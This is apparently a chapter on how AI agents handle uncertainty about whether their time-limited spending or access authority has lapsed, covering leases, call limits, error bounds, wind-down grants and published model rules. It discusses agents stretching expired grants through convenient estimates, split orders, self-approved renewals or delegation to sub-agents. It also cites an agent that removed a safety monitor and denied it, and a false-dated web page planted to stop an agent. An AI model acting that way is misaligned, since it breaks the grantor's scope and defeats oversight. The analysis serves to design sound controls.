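- **A timer.** The bank can refuse requests once its monotonic clock shows that 40 seconds have passed since the last new heartbeat. Drift is negligible over so short a time, but a heartbeat that the network delays starts the timer late, and the timer must keep running while the machine is suspended.
- **A count.** The bank can accept at most ten calls for each heartbeat. If it accepts only the newest heartbeat, the silence then costs at most ten unauthorised calls, but those calls could come at any time.

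With neither, nothing limits the overrun until the connection returns or somebody intervenes. The bank also has to save the last number it received, or it could accept old heartbeats again after a restart.

### Ending a grant on an event

Suppose the manager lets the purchasing agent spend until a set of office chairs arrives. The grant names the event and the party whose signed statement will prove it. When the chairs arrive, that party sends the statement to the bank, and the bank refuses later payments. This requires no clock, and the authority ends when the reason for it ends, whereas an expiry date would only be an estimate of when that happens.

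If the statement never reaches the bank, the agent keeps its authority, as with any message that withdraws a grant. The agent also keeps it if the chairs never arrive. It is safer to end the grant on an event that the verifier can see for itself. If the grant allows one payment for one order, which amounts to a count limit of one, the bank ends it by making the payment, and nobody has to report anything.

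When the event happens elsewhere, it matters who certifies it. The agent often knows first that a task is complete, but an agent that wrongly believes it has more to do won't report it. The supplier may profit from further orders, so it has a reason to delay. The employee who receives the chairs is a better choice. Zhou and Zhang warn that restricting a source to "yes" or "no" doesn't give it the right to decide, so the grant has to say whose answer counts.

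Zhu and Wang address a similar problem in approving new versions of an agent. They don't let an agent certify itself, and they judge a certifier's independence by who controls it, not by its name. Under that rule, a sub-agent controlled by the purchasing agent couldn't certify that the chairs had arrived. Their proof assumes that the system has correctly identified who controls each certifier, and in practice somebody has to establish that.

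Ending the grant may not end everything the agent started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may have used its credential to create another token or a lasting job, or to approve an action that takes effect without checking the credential again. If the purchasing agent set up a monthly delivery of paper, the deliveries could continue after the chairs arrive. The paper's protocol treats such tokens, jobs and actions as open or unknown until it has evidence that they have ended.

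### Combining a count with a time limit

An agent that makes 100 calls a second under a 60-second lease can make up to 6,000 calls after the grantor withdraws its authority, compared with 50 under a 50-call limit. A slow agent can make fewer calls under the lease than under the call limit. The table assumes that clocks are correct and that the withdrawal comes just after a renewal, which is the worst moment.

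| Agent's speed | 60-second lease | 50-call limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 calls a second | 6,000 calls in 60 seconds | 50 calls in half a second |
| 0.78 calls a second | 47 calls in 60 seconds | 50 calls in 64 seconds |
| 1 call every three days | at most 1 call | 50 calls in about five months |

The middle row uses the average speed of each worker in Deochake's test with ordinary tokens. At that speed, the two limits allow almost the same number of calls. The lease is stricter for agents that make fewer than 50 calls in 60 seconds, or about 0.83 a second, and the count is stricter for faster ones.

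Parakhin concludes that agents faster than about ten operations a second shouldn't hold time-limited credentials. A credential with both limits seems better, because the agent then stops at whichever limit it reaches first:

calls after withdrawal ≤ the smaller of n and v × L

The fast agent can make at most 50 more calls, and the slow one loses its authority within 60 seconds. The slow agent can wait to request a lease until it has something to buy, instead of renewing one every minute for the three days between orders.

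The two limits also protect against different faults. If an attacker sets the bank's clock back a day, the lease lasts too long, but the call count still stops the agent. If the bank loses its record of past calls, the lease still ends on time. Using both limits causes more false expiry, since a busy agent may run out of calls long before its time is up.

Renewal can undo this protection. If a server automatically grants another 50 calls whenever the agent runs out, and the server's clock is an hour slow, it will keep renewing until 18:00 instead of 17:00. A grant with a fixed end therefore also needs a total limit that no server can renew. The manager could authorise the purchasing agent to make at most five payments, totalling no more than $2,000, until 17:00:00 UTC. If the bank keeps a reliable record of those payments, the agent can't spend more than $2,000 even if every clock is wrong.

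## What an agent should do when it cannot tell whether its authority has lapsed

A spending limit caps what the purchasing agent can cost the company, but the agent still has to decide whether to make its next payment. Its authority ends at 17:00:00 UTC, and the manager who could renew the grant is on leave. The agent's clock reads 16:58:30, but suppose it may be wrong by up to two minutes in either direction, so the authority may already have lapsed. The bank should refuse a payment if it can't confirm that the grant is valid, but the bank's clock may be slow too, and some actions, such as deleting a local file, never reach a verifier.

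### Three states instead of two

A program that compares one clock reading with the end of a grant gets a yes or a no, even when the clock isn't accurate enough to support either. A program that works out the earliest and latest time it could be now can distinguish three states:

- The grant is *surely valid* if even the latest possible time is before the end.
- It is *surely lapsed* if even the earliest possible time is at or after the end.
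- Its state is *unknown* if the end falls between the earliest and latest possible times.

For a clock that reads C, with an error bound of ε, and a grant that ends at E:

surely valid if C + ε < E

surely lapsed if C − ε ≥ E

unknown otherwise

The purchasing agent can tell only that the time is between 16:56:30 and 17:00:30, so the state is unknown. It became unknown when the agent's clock reached 16:58:00 and will stay unknown until the clock reads 17:02:00.

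A database that uses Google's TrueTime can wait out its clock uncertainty, which lasts only a few milliseconds. An agent may go minutes or days without knowing whether its authority has lapsed, so it needs instructions for that period.

Leases given as durations leave much less doubt about whether they have expired. With a 600-second lease and clocks accurate to 200 ppm, the lease's state is unknown for about half a second. But if the holder's machine restarts and loses its count, the state is unknown until the holder gets a renewal or finds a usable wall clock. An agent with only dated text and no clock can never reach "surely valid", because it cannot set an upper limit on the current time.

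The end of the grant can be uncertain as well. Suppose the manager wrote "until the end of 30 June" without a time zone. That day ends at 10:00 UTC on 30 June in the world's earliest time zone and at 12:00 UTC on 1 July in the latest. Even with a perfect clock, the agent could not tell during those 26 hours whether its authority had lapsed.

The agent's certainty depends on the error bound. If the clock is ten minutes slow and the harness's bound is only two, the agent will still be sure its grant is valid several minutes after it expires. The harness should therefore raise the bound when the clock may have become less accurate, for example after the machine resumes from a saved state or loses contact with its time servers.

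### The chance that the grant has lapsed

The possible times for the purchasing agent span 240 seconds, from 16:56:30 to 17:00:30. The last 30 of those seconds come after the end of the grant. If all the times are equally likely, the chance that the authority has lapsed is 30/240, or 12.5%. In general, while the state is unknown:

chance of lapse = (C + ε − E) / 2ε

The chance that the agent's authority has expired rises by one percentage point every 2.4 seconds and reaches 50% when the clock reads 17:00:00. If the agent needs another minute to write and send the order, the chance that the payment happens after the authority expires is 37.5%.

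The assumption that all times are equally likely has a large influence on the result:

| Assumption about the clock | Chance of lapse at 16:58:30 |
|---|---|
| All errors up to two minutes are equally likely | 12.5% |
| Small errors are likelier, and the likelihood falls steadily to zero at two minutes | 3.1% |
| The clock can only be slow, by up to two minutes | 25% |
| The clock can only be fast, by up to two minutes | 0% |

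A virtual machine that has just resumed from a saved state is more likely to have a slow clock, so 25% may be the best estimate for it. An agent that knows only that its clock is accurate to within two minutes has no good basis for choosing a row. The three states require only the error bound, an advantage over any rule that uses probabilities.

### Treating every doubt as an end

Under a strict rule, the agent treats "unknown" as "lapsed" and stops making payments once its clock reads 16:58:00. If the error bound holds and payments take effect at once, the agent never pays after its authority lapses. A tester can check from a log whether the agent followed the rule, because the rule involves no estimate of costs or odds.

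The drawback is false expiry, where the agent stops while its authority is still valid. If the clock is two minutes fast, the agent stops at a true time of 16:56:00 and loses four minutes of valid authority, but if it is two minutes slow, the agent loses nothing. The average loss is two minutes if all errors are equally likely. These losses hardly matter for a 30-day grant, but four minutes is most of a five-minute lease. An agent with no clock could never act.

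With the manager on leave, four minutes of doubt could delay the order by two weeks.

### Weighing delay against harm

Another approach is to compare what the agent risks by acting with what it risks by waiting. Let p be the chance that the authority has lapsed. Let H be the harm done by an unauthorised act, and D the cost of a needless delay. (D stood for the time between a check and its effect in an earlier section, but here it is an amount of money.)

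If the agent pays, it does harm only if the authority has lapsed, so the expected loss is p × H. If it waits, the delay is needless only if the authority was still valid, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × D. Paying is better when

p × H < (1 − p) × D

which rearranges to

p < D / (D + H)

Suppose waiting would cost the company a $50 discount. The order might be for $5,000 of custom furniture that can't be returned, or for office supplies, where the worst outcome is a $20 return fee.

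| | H = $5,000 | H = $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable chance of lapse | about 1% | about 71% |
| Expected loss from paying at 12.5% | $625 | $2.50 |
| Expected loss from waiting at 12.5% | $43.75 | $43.75 |
| Decision at 16:58:30 | wait | pay |
| Clock reading at which the agent stops paying | 16:58:02 | 17:00:51 |

For the furniture, weighing costs gives the agent only about two seconds more than the strict rule does. At a 12.5% chance of lapse, the delay would have to cost more than $714 to justify the payment, so the agent should wait even if the delay cost $500 instead of $50.

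The result is harder to accept for the office supplies. The agent would keep buying until its clock read 17:00:51, even though its own best estimate by then would be that the grant had ended 51 seconds earlier. The arithmetic is correct for the costs supplied, but the agent has in effect extended a grant that the manager set to end at 17:00:00.

### Whose decision the risk is

The main objection to weighing costs is that the authority belongs to the manager, so the agent has no right to weigh it against a discount. An employee whose access to the company account ends at 17:00 may not use it at 17:01, even for a bargain. OpenAI (2025) takes a similar position in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The Model Spec requires an agent to always keep to the scope it agreed with the user, even if going outside it seems to be in the user's best interest.

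That rule isn't enough to decide the case. At 16:58:30, the payment is probably still within the scope, so the agent would only be risking a breach. But the agent can't estimate that risk well, because it may not know why the manager chose 17:00. The budget system might give the money to another agent at that moment, or accountants might close the books. In either case, H could be far more than the price of the goods.

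An agent biased toward finishing its task will also tend to choose estimates that favour acting. Suppose the agent assumes that small clock errors are more likely than large ones, which cuts its estimate of the chance of lapse to 3.1%. It also puts the harm at $1,500, because somebody would probably buy the furniture second-hand. The expected loss is now about $47 from paying and about $48 from waiting, so the agent pays. Neither assumption is absurd, and a person reading the agent's reasoning afterwards might not object to either.

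Dividing the order can have the same effect. If the agent splits a $5,000 order into 250 orders of $20 and compares each with the full $50 cost of delay, every order passes. Each order should be compared with only its share of that cost, which is 20 cents. The highest acceptable chance of lapse then returns to about 1%.

Predicting what the manager would want is also no substitute for a renewal. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 version about instructions that people might revise if they thought about them longer. OpenAI wants the model to help people reflect, but not to treat a prediction of what they may eventually decide as a decision they have already made. An agent that is confident the manager would have extended the grant by five minutes has a reason to ask, but the grant still ends at 17:00:00.

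These objections apply to an agent that sets its own threshold, and they are much weaker if the grantor sets it in advance. The manager could write that, when the time is uncertain, the agent may still place orders of up to $20 until its clock reads 17:00:00. The manager has then accepted a known risk, and the harness can apply the rule without any estimate from the model. Without such a provision, the agent should follow the strict rule.

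### When stopping does harm

The strict rule assumes that stopping is safe, which is not always true. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new server, and the website is offline until the move is complete. Halfway through, the agent can no longer tell whether its authority has lapsed. If it stops, customers may be unable to log in all weekend. If the delay would cost $40,000 and acting without authority would cause $5,000 in harm, then under the cost calculation, the agent should finish unless the probability that its authority has lapsed is above 89%.

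This is a serious objection to the strict rule, but it is weaker than it seems. The agent has a third option, to restore the old server and postpone the move. It also doesn't follow that the agent should judge when the exception applies. Almost any unfinished job looks urgent to the agent doing it, and someone trying to manipulate the agent would describe stopping as a disaster.

A grantor can deal with most such cases by issuing a separate grant for winding down. The grant to move the records might end at 17:00, while a narrower grant lasts until 17:30 and covers only restoring the old server, saving a record of the work and reporting. If the agent's clock may be wrong by up to two minutes, the agent cannot tell at a reading of 16:58:30 whether the main grant has expired, but it can be sure the wind-down grant is valid until the clock reads 17:28:00. If restoring the server can take ten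 minutes, the agent has to begin by 17:18:00 on its clock.

Preparation also reduces the harm. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec asks an agent planning an irreversible action to consider what would happen if the system shut down abruptly, and suggests making backups and doing a trial run first. An expiry is easier to prepare for than a crash because the agent knows roughly when it will come. The agent shouldn't take the website offline at 16:50 for an hour-long move if its authority will expire before the move is finished.

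Sometimes the grantor has made no such provision. An agent that controls the heating in a greenhouse may become unsure of its authority on a frosty night while the grower is asleep. Stopping should mean that the agent makes no more changes, not that it turns the heating off. If the last setting would keep the plants alive, the agent can leave it in place. If the heating fails without regular adjustment, continuing to apply the grower's own settings until somebody answers seems defensible, because the action is narrow and the grower can easily end it. The same reasoning would not justify ordering a new heater. A grower who wants the agent to continue in such a case should say so in the grant.

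### What to do, in order

An agent whose authority is in doubt has better choices than acting as if nothing were wrong or freezing in the middle of a task. For the purchasing agent, a sensible order is:

1. Seek a better time source.
2. Ask for a renewal.
3. Start nothing irreversible.
4. Bring current work to a safe state, within what the grantor has already authorised.
5. Report what happened.
6. Wait.

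The agent should hold back irreversible actions from the moment the doubt arises, including while it carries out the first two steps.

#### A better time source

A time check usually costs almost nothing and shows whether the agent's authority has lapsed. If the reading is accurate to 50 milliseconds, the agent will remain unsure only if the true time is within 50 milliseconds of 17:00:00. The chance of that is about one in 2,400 if all times in the four-minute range are equally likely. Even for the office supplies, where paying carries an expected loss of only $2.50, checking the time first makes sense if it costs less than that.

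Suppose the agent asks the bank for its time and receives 16:59:10, with an error of at most five seconds. The agent's own clock puts the time between about 16:56:30 and 17:00:30, and the bank's puts it between 16:59:05 and 16:59:15. The true time must lie in both ranges, so the grant is still valid, with at least 45 seconds left. The agent can pay if the payment will take effect within those 45 seconds.

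If the bank's answer is 17:04:00 instead, the ranges don't overlap, so at least one clock has exceeded its error bound. The agent can't tell which from these readings. It should treat the state as unknown and report the fault.

The harness should fix the list of time sources in advance, because an agent that can keep checking clocks will usually find one that shows a time before its authority expires. Suppose the authority expired at 17:00:00, the true time is 17:00:30, and the agent can consult five independent clocks, each equally likely to be fast or slow by any amount up to two minutes. The chance that at least one reads earlier than 17:00:00 is about 90%. The agent also shouldn't reset the system clock to match a preferred source, because that would change the result of every other time check on the machine.

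#### A renewal

The agent should send its request to the manager or to a deputy named in the grant. The request should state the order, when the grant ends, the clock reading with its possible error, and the consequences of waiting, so that someone reading it on a phone can decide without looking anything up.

If the manager does not answer a renewal request, the agent's authority is not renewed. The agent must not use any access it has to the manager's email account to approve its own request, or look for another credential that still works. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model may not gather credentials as a goal of its own, and only the original user or developer may approve a change of scope. The second rule could cause a problem while the manager is on leave, so the grant should name a deputy from the start.

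#### Irreversible actions and unfinished work

The agent should not pay, sign a contract, delete files or send an email to a customer while its authority is in doubt. It can still draft an order for someone else to send if it has separate permission to write drafts. Even reversible purchases have to wait, because being able to undo an action doesn't make it authorised.

OpenAI prefers actions that the agent can reverse on its own to those that require the user's help. This preference is sensible while the agent has authority, but it can lead to mistakes near the end of a grant. Suppose an agent places an order at 16:58, its authority ends at 17:00, and the supplier allows cancellations for 30 minutes. At 17:10 the supplier would still accept a cancellation, but the agent may no longer have permission to make one. Near an expiry, an action is safely reversible only if somebody whose authority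 will continue knows about it and can reverse it.

For the purchasing agent, a safe state might mean releasing goods it has reserved but not paid for and telling its sub-agents to stop. These steps also need authority, either from a wind-down grant or from a permission that doesn't end at 17:00. The agent must not hand the payment to a sub-agent whose token lasts until 17:30. OpenAI's 2025 rules required sub-agents to work under the same scope and obey requests to stop. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version adds that a model should not get around restrictions by delegating.

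#### Reporting and waiting

The agent's report should list the payments it made while its authority was certainly valid, any it made while the authority's status was unknown, the orders that remain open, and the clock readings it relied on. If a payment request timed out, the agent should report the outcome as unknown. The harness should record the same events separately, since an agent's own account can be false. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

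Waiting doesn't make the grant valid again. When the purchasing agent's clock reaches 17:02:00, the state changes from unknown to surely lapsed, and after that the agent can pay only under a new grant. The harness can suspend the agent and wake it when a renewal arrives. If the agent stays active and reconsiders every few seconds, it has many chances to rationalize an exception.

### A false date that stops the agent

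An agent that treats every doubt about its authority as the end of that authority is easier for an attacker to stop. An attacker who wants the purchasing agent to miss an order might put a web page dated 1 July where the agent will read it on 30 June. The attacker doesn't have to alter the bank's clock, because the page only has to make the agent unsure whether its authority has lapsed.

The three states limit the damage from a page that gives a false date, because the page should move the agent only to "unknown", not to "surely lapsed". In the unknown state, the agent pauses and checks a clock, which takes about a second. The agent should take steps that are hard to undo, such as destroying its credentials or cancelling orders it has already paid for, only after a reliable source shows that the grant has surely lapsed. If the agent treated "unknown" as "surely lapsed", one false date could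 cause permanent loss.

The harness can also use its monotonic clock to check a reported time. Suppose it had a reliable time reading at 16:00:00 and the clock has since counted 58 minutes and 30 seconds. If the clock drifts by at most 200 ppm, the count is wrong by at most 0.7 seconds, so the time is 16:58:30 to within about a second. The harness can then reject a page, tool or time server that gives the date as 1 July. The clock must keep counting while the machine is suspended, or a real overnight pause would look like an attack.

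This defence fails if the original reading was false. If an attacker controls every time source the harness uses, the agent may conclude that its grant has certainly lapsed and stop. The agent can do little about this, so the harness should alert a person whenever the agent stops because of a date.

Whether the strict rule is still worthwhile depends on the harm from each kind of error. If a needless stop costs $50 (D) and an unauthorised order costs $5,000 (H), one unauthorised order costs as much as 100 needless stops. An attacker who can cause only a few stops therefore does less damage than one who can cause a single unauthorised order. But if the agent watches for intruders, the attacker's main aim may be to stop it. Such an agent needs an authenticated time source and a backup that takes over when it stops.

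Repeated false dates can also trigger so many renewal requests that people start approving them without reading, a habit OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec also warns about. After two or three false alarms, the harness should report a possible attack on the agent's time source instead of sending another renewal request.

### Published rules

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec requires every scope to include a shutdown timer. When the time is up, the agent must stop acting until somebody confirms a new scope. OpenAI also suggests keeping the scope in a structured record, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, so that software can enforce it. These rules have the highest level of authority in the document, so users and developers can't override them.

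The section on scope has no instruction for an agent that doesn't know whether the timer has run out, and it doesn't specify whose clock counts or how much error to allow. In an example from the same section, an agent proposes to book a business trip and complete all reservations "within 24 hours" without specifying when the 24 hours begin. The user's approval is the natural starting point.

Other parts of the document apply less directly, because OpenAI wrote them for uncertainty about what people want, not about the time. When a user's goals are unclear, OpenAI wants an agent to be cautious and keep the expected irreversible costs low. If the agent is still unsure how to balance cost, speed and side effects, it may make reasonable assumptions, as long as the result would be acceptable across the plausible situations. For the purchasing agent, one plausible situation is that the grant ended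 30 seconds ago, which would make a $5,000 payment unacceptable, so on this reading the guidance supports waiting.

The Model Spec also tells models to consider the time between messages when deciding whether earlier context is still relevant. This is good advice for an agent returning to an old approval, but many models ignore timestamps.

OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026, but it is unclear whether that version still includes the timer. Constantin doesn't mention it, nor does Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a German account of the new rules on memory and context. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the timer may well remain, but a developer who relies on it should check the current text.

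Under the new version, according to Cornelißen, a model that uses saved information should now consider whether that information is out of date, and should state its assumption or ask before an unclear, sensitive or costly action. In one example, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first when the payee's bank details have changed. An approaching or uncertain expiry seems at least as good a reason to ask. The model should also not turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference, which fits the idea that permission for one order does not extend to the next.

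Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI added a section requiring the model to support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, but lowered the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the second change but passes on an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A company that wants its agents to avoid irreversible actions when the time is uncertain should write that into its own instructions instead of relying on the default.

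Another rule, still at the highest level, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test. This matters because some models have taken an unexpected date as a sign of a test. Without the rule, a model might reason that a payment in December 2026 must be simulated and that its expired grant therefore doesn't matter.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment in situations that no rule covers, and says this judgment should stay faithful to human intent and oversight. An agent that doesn't know the time is in such a situation. It could judge that it should ask for a renewal, or that a small purchase is harmless. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document, so even a precise rule would need enforcement by software.

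Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* has firmer rules on stopping. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code will guide model development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under these rules, an agent whose grant has surely lapsed must stop. If the grant is in doubt, the ranking favours waiting, although it is less obvious that a payment at 16:58:30 would break a rule.

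Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, relies more on character and virtue than on rules of action, as Mowshowitz notes when comparing it with OpenAI's approach. A model of good character might handle an unforeseen case better than one that follows a list of rules. But the grantor can't predict from a description of character whether the agent will stop at 16:58:00 or 17:00:51.

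A grantor can settle this in the grant itself. OpenAI's suggested record has a free-text field for additional details, which could hold everything below except the end time:

| Item | Entry for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| End of authority to pay | 17:00:00 UTC |
| Clock that counts | the harness's clock, with a stated error bound |
| If the time is uncertain | make no payments; check the bank's time once |
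| Authority to wind down | until 17:15:00 UTC, only to release unpaid reservations and report |
| Who can renew | the manager, or a named deputy in the finance department |
| If nobody answers | wait; silence is not approval |
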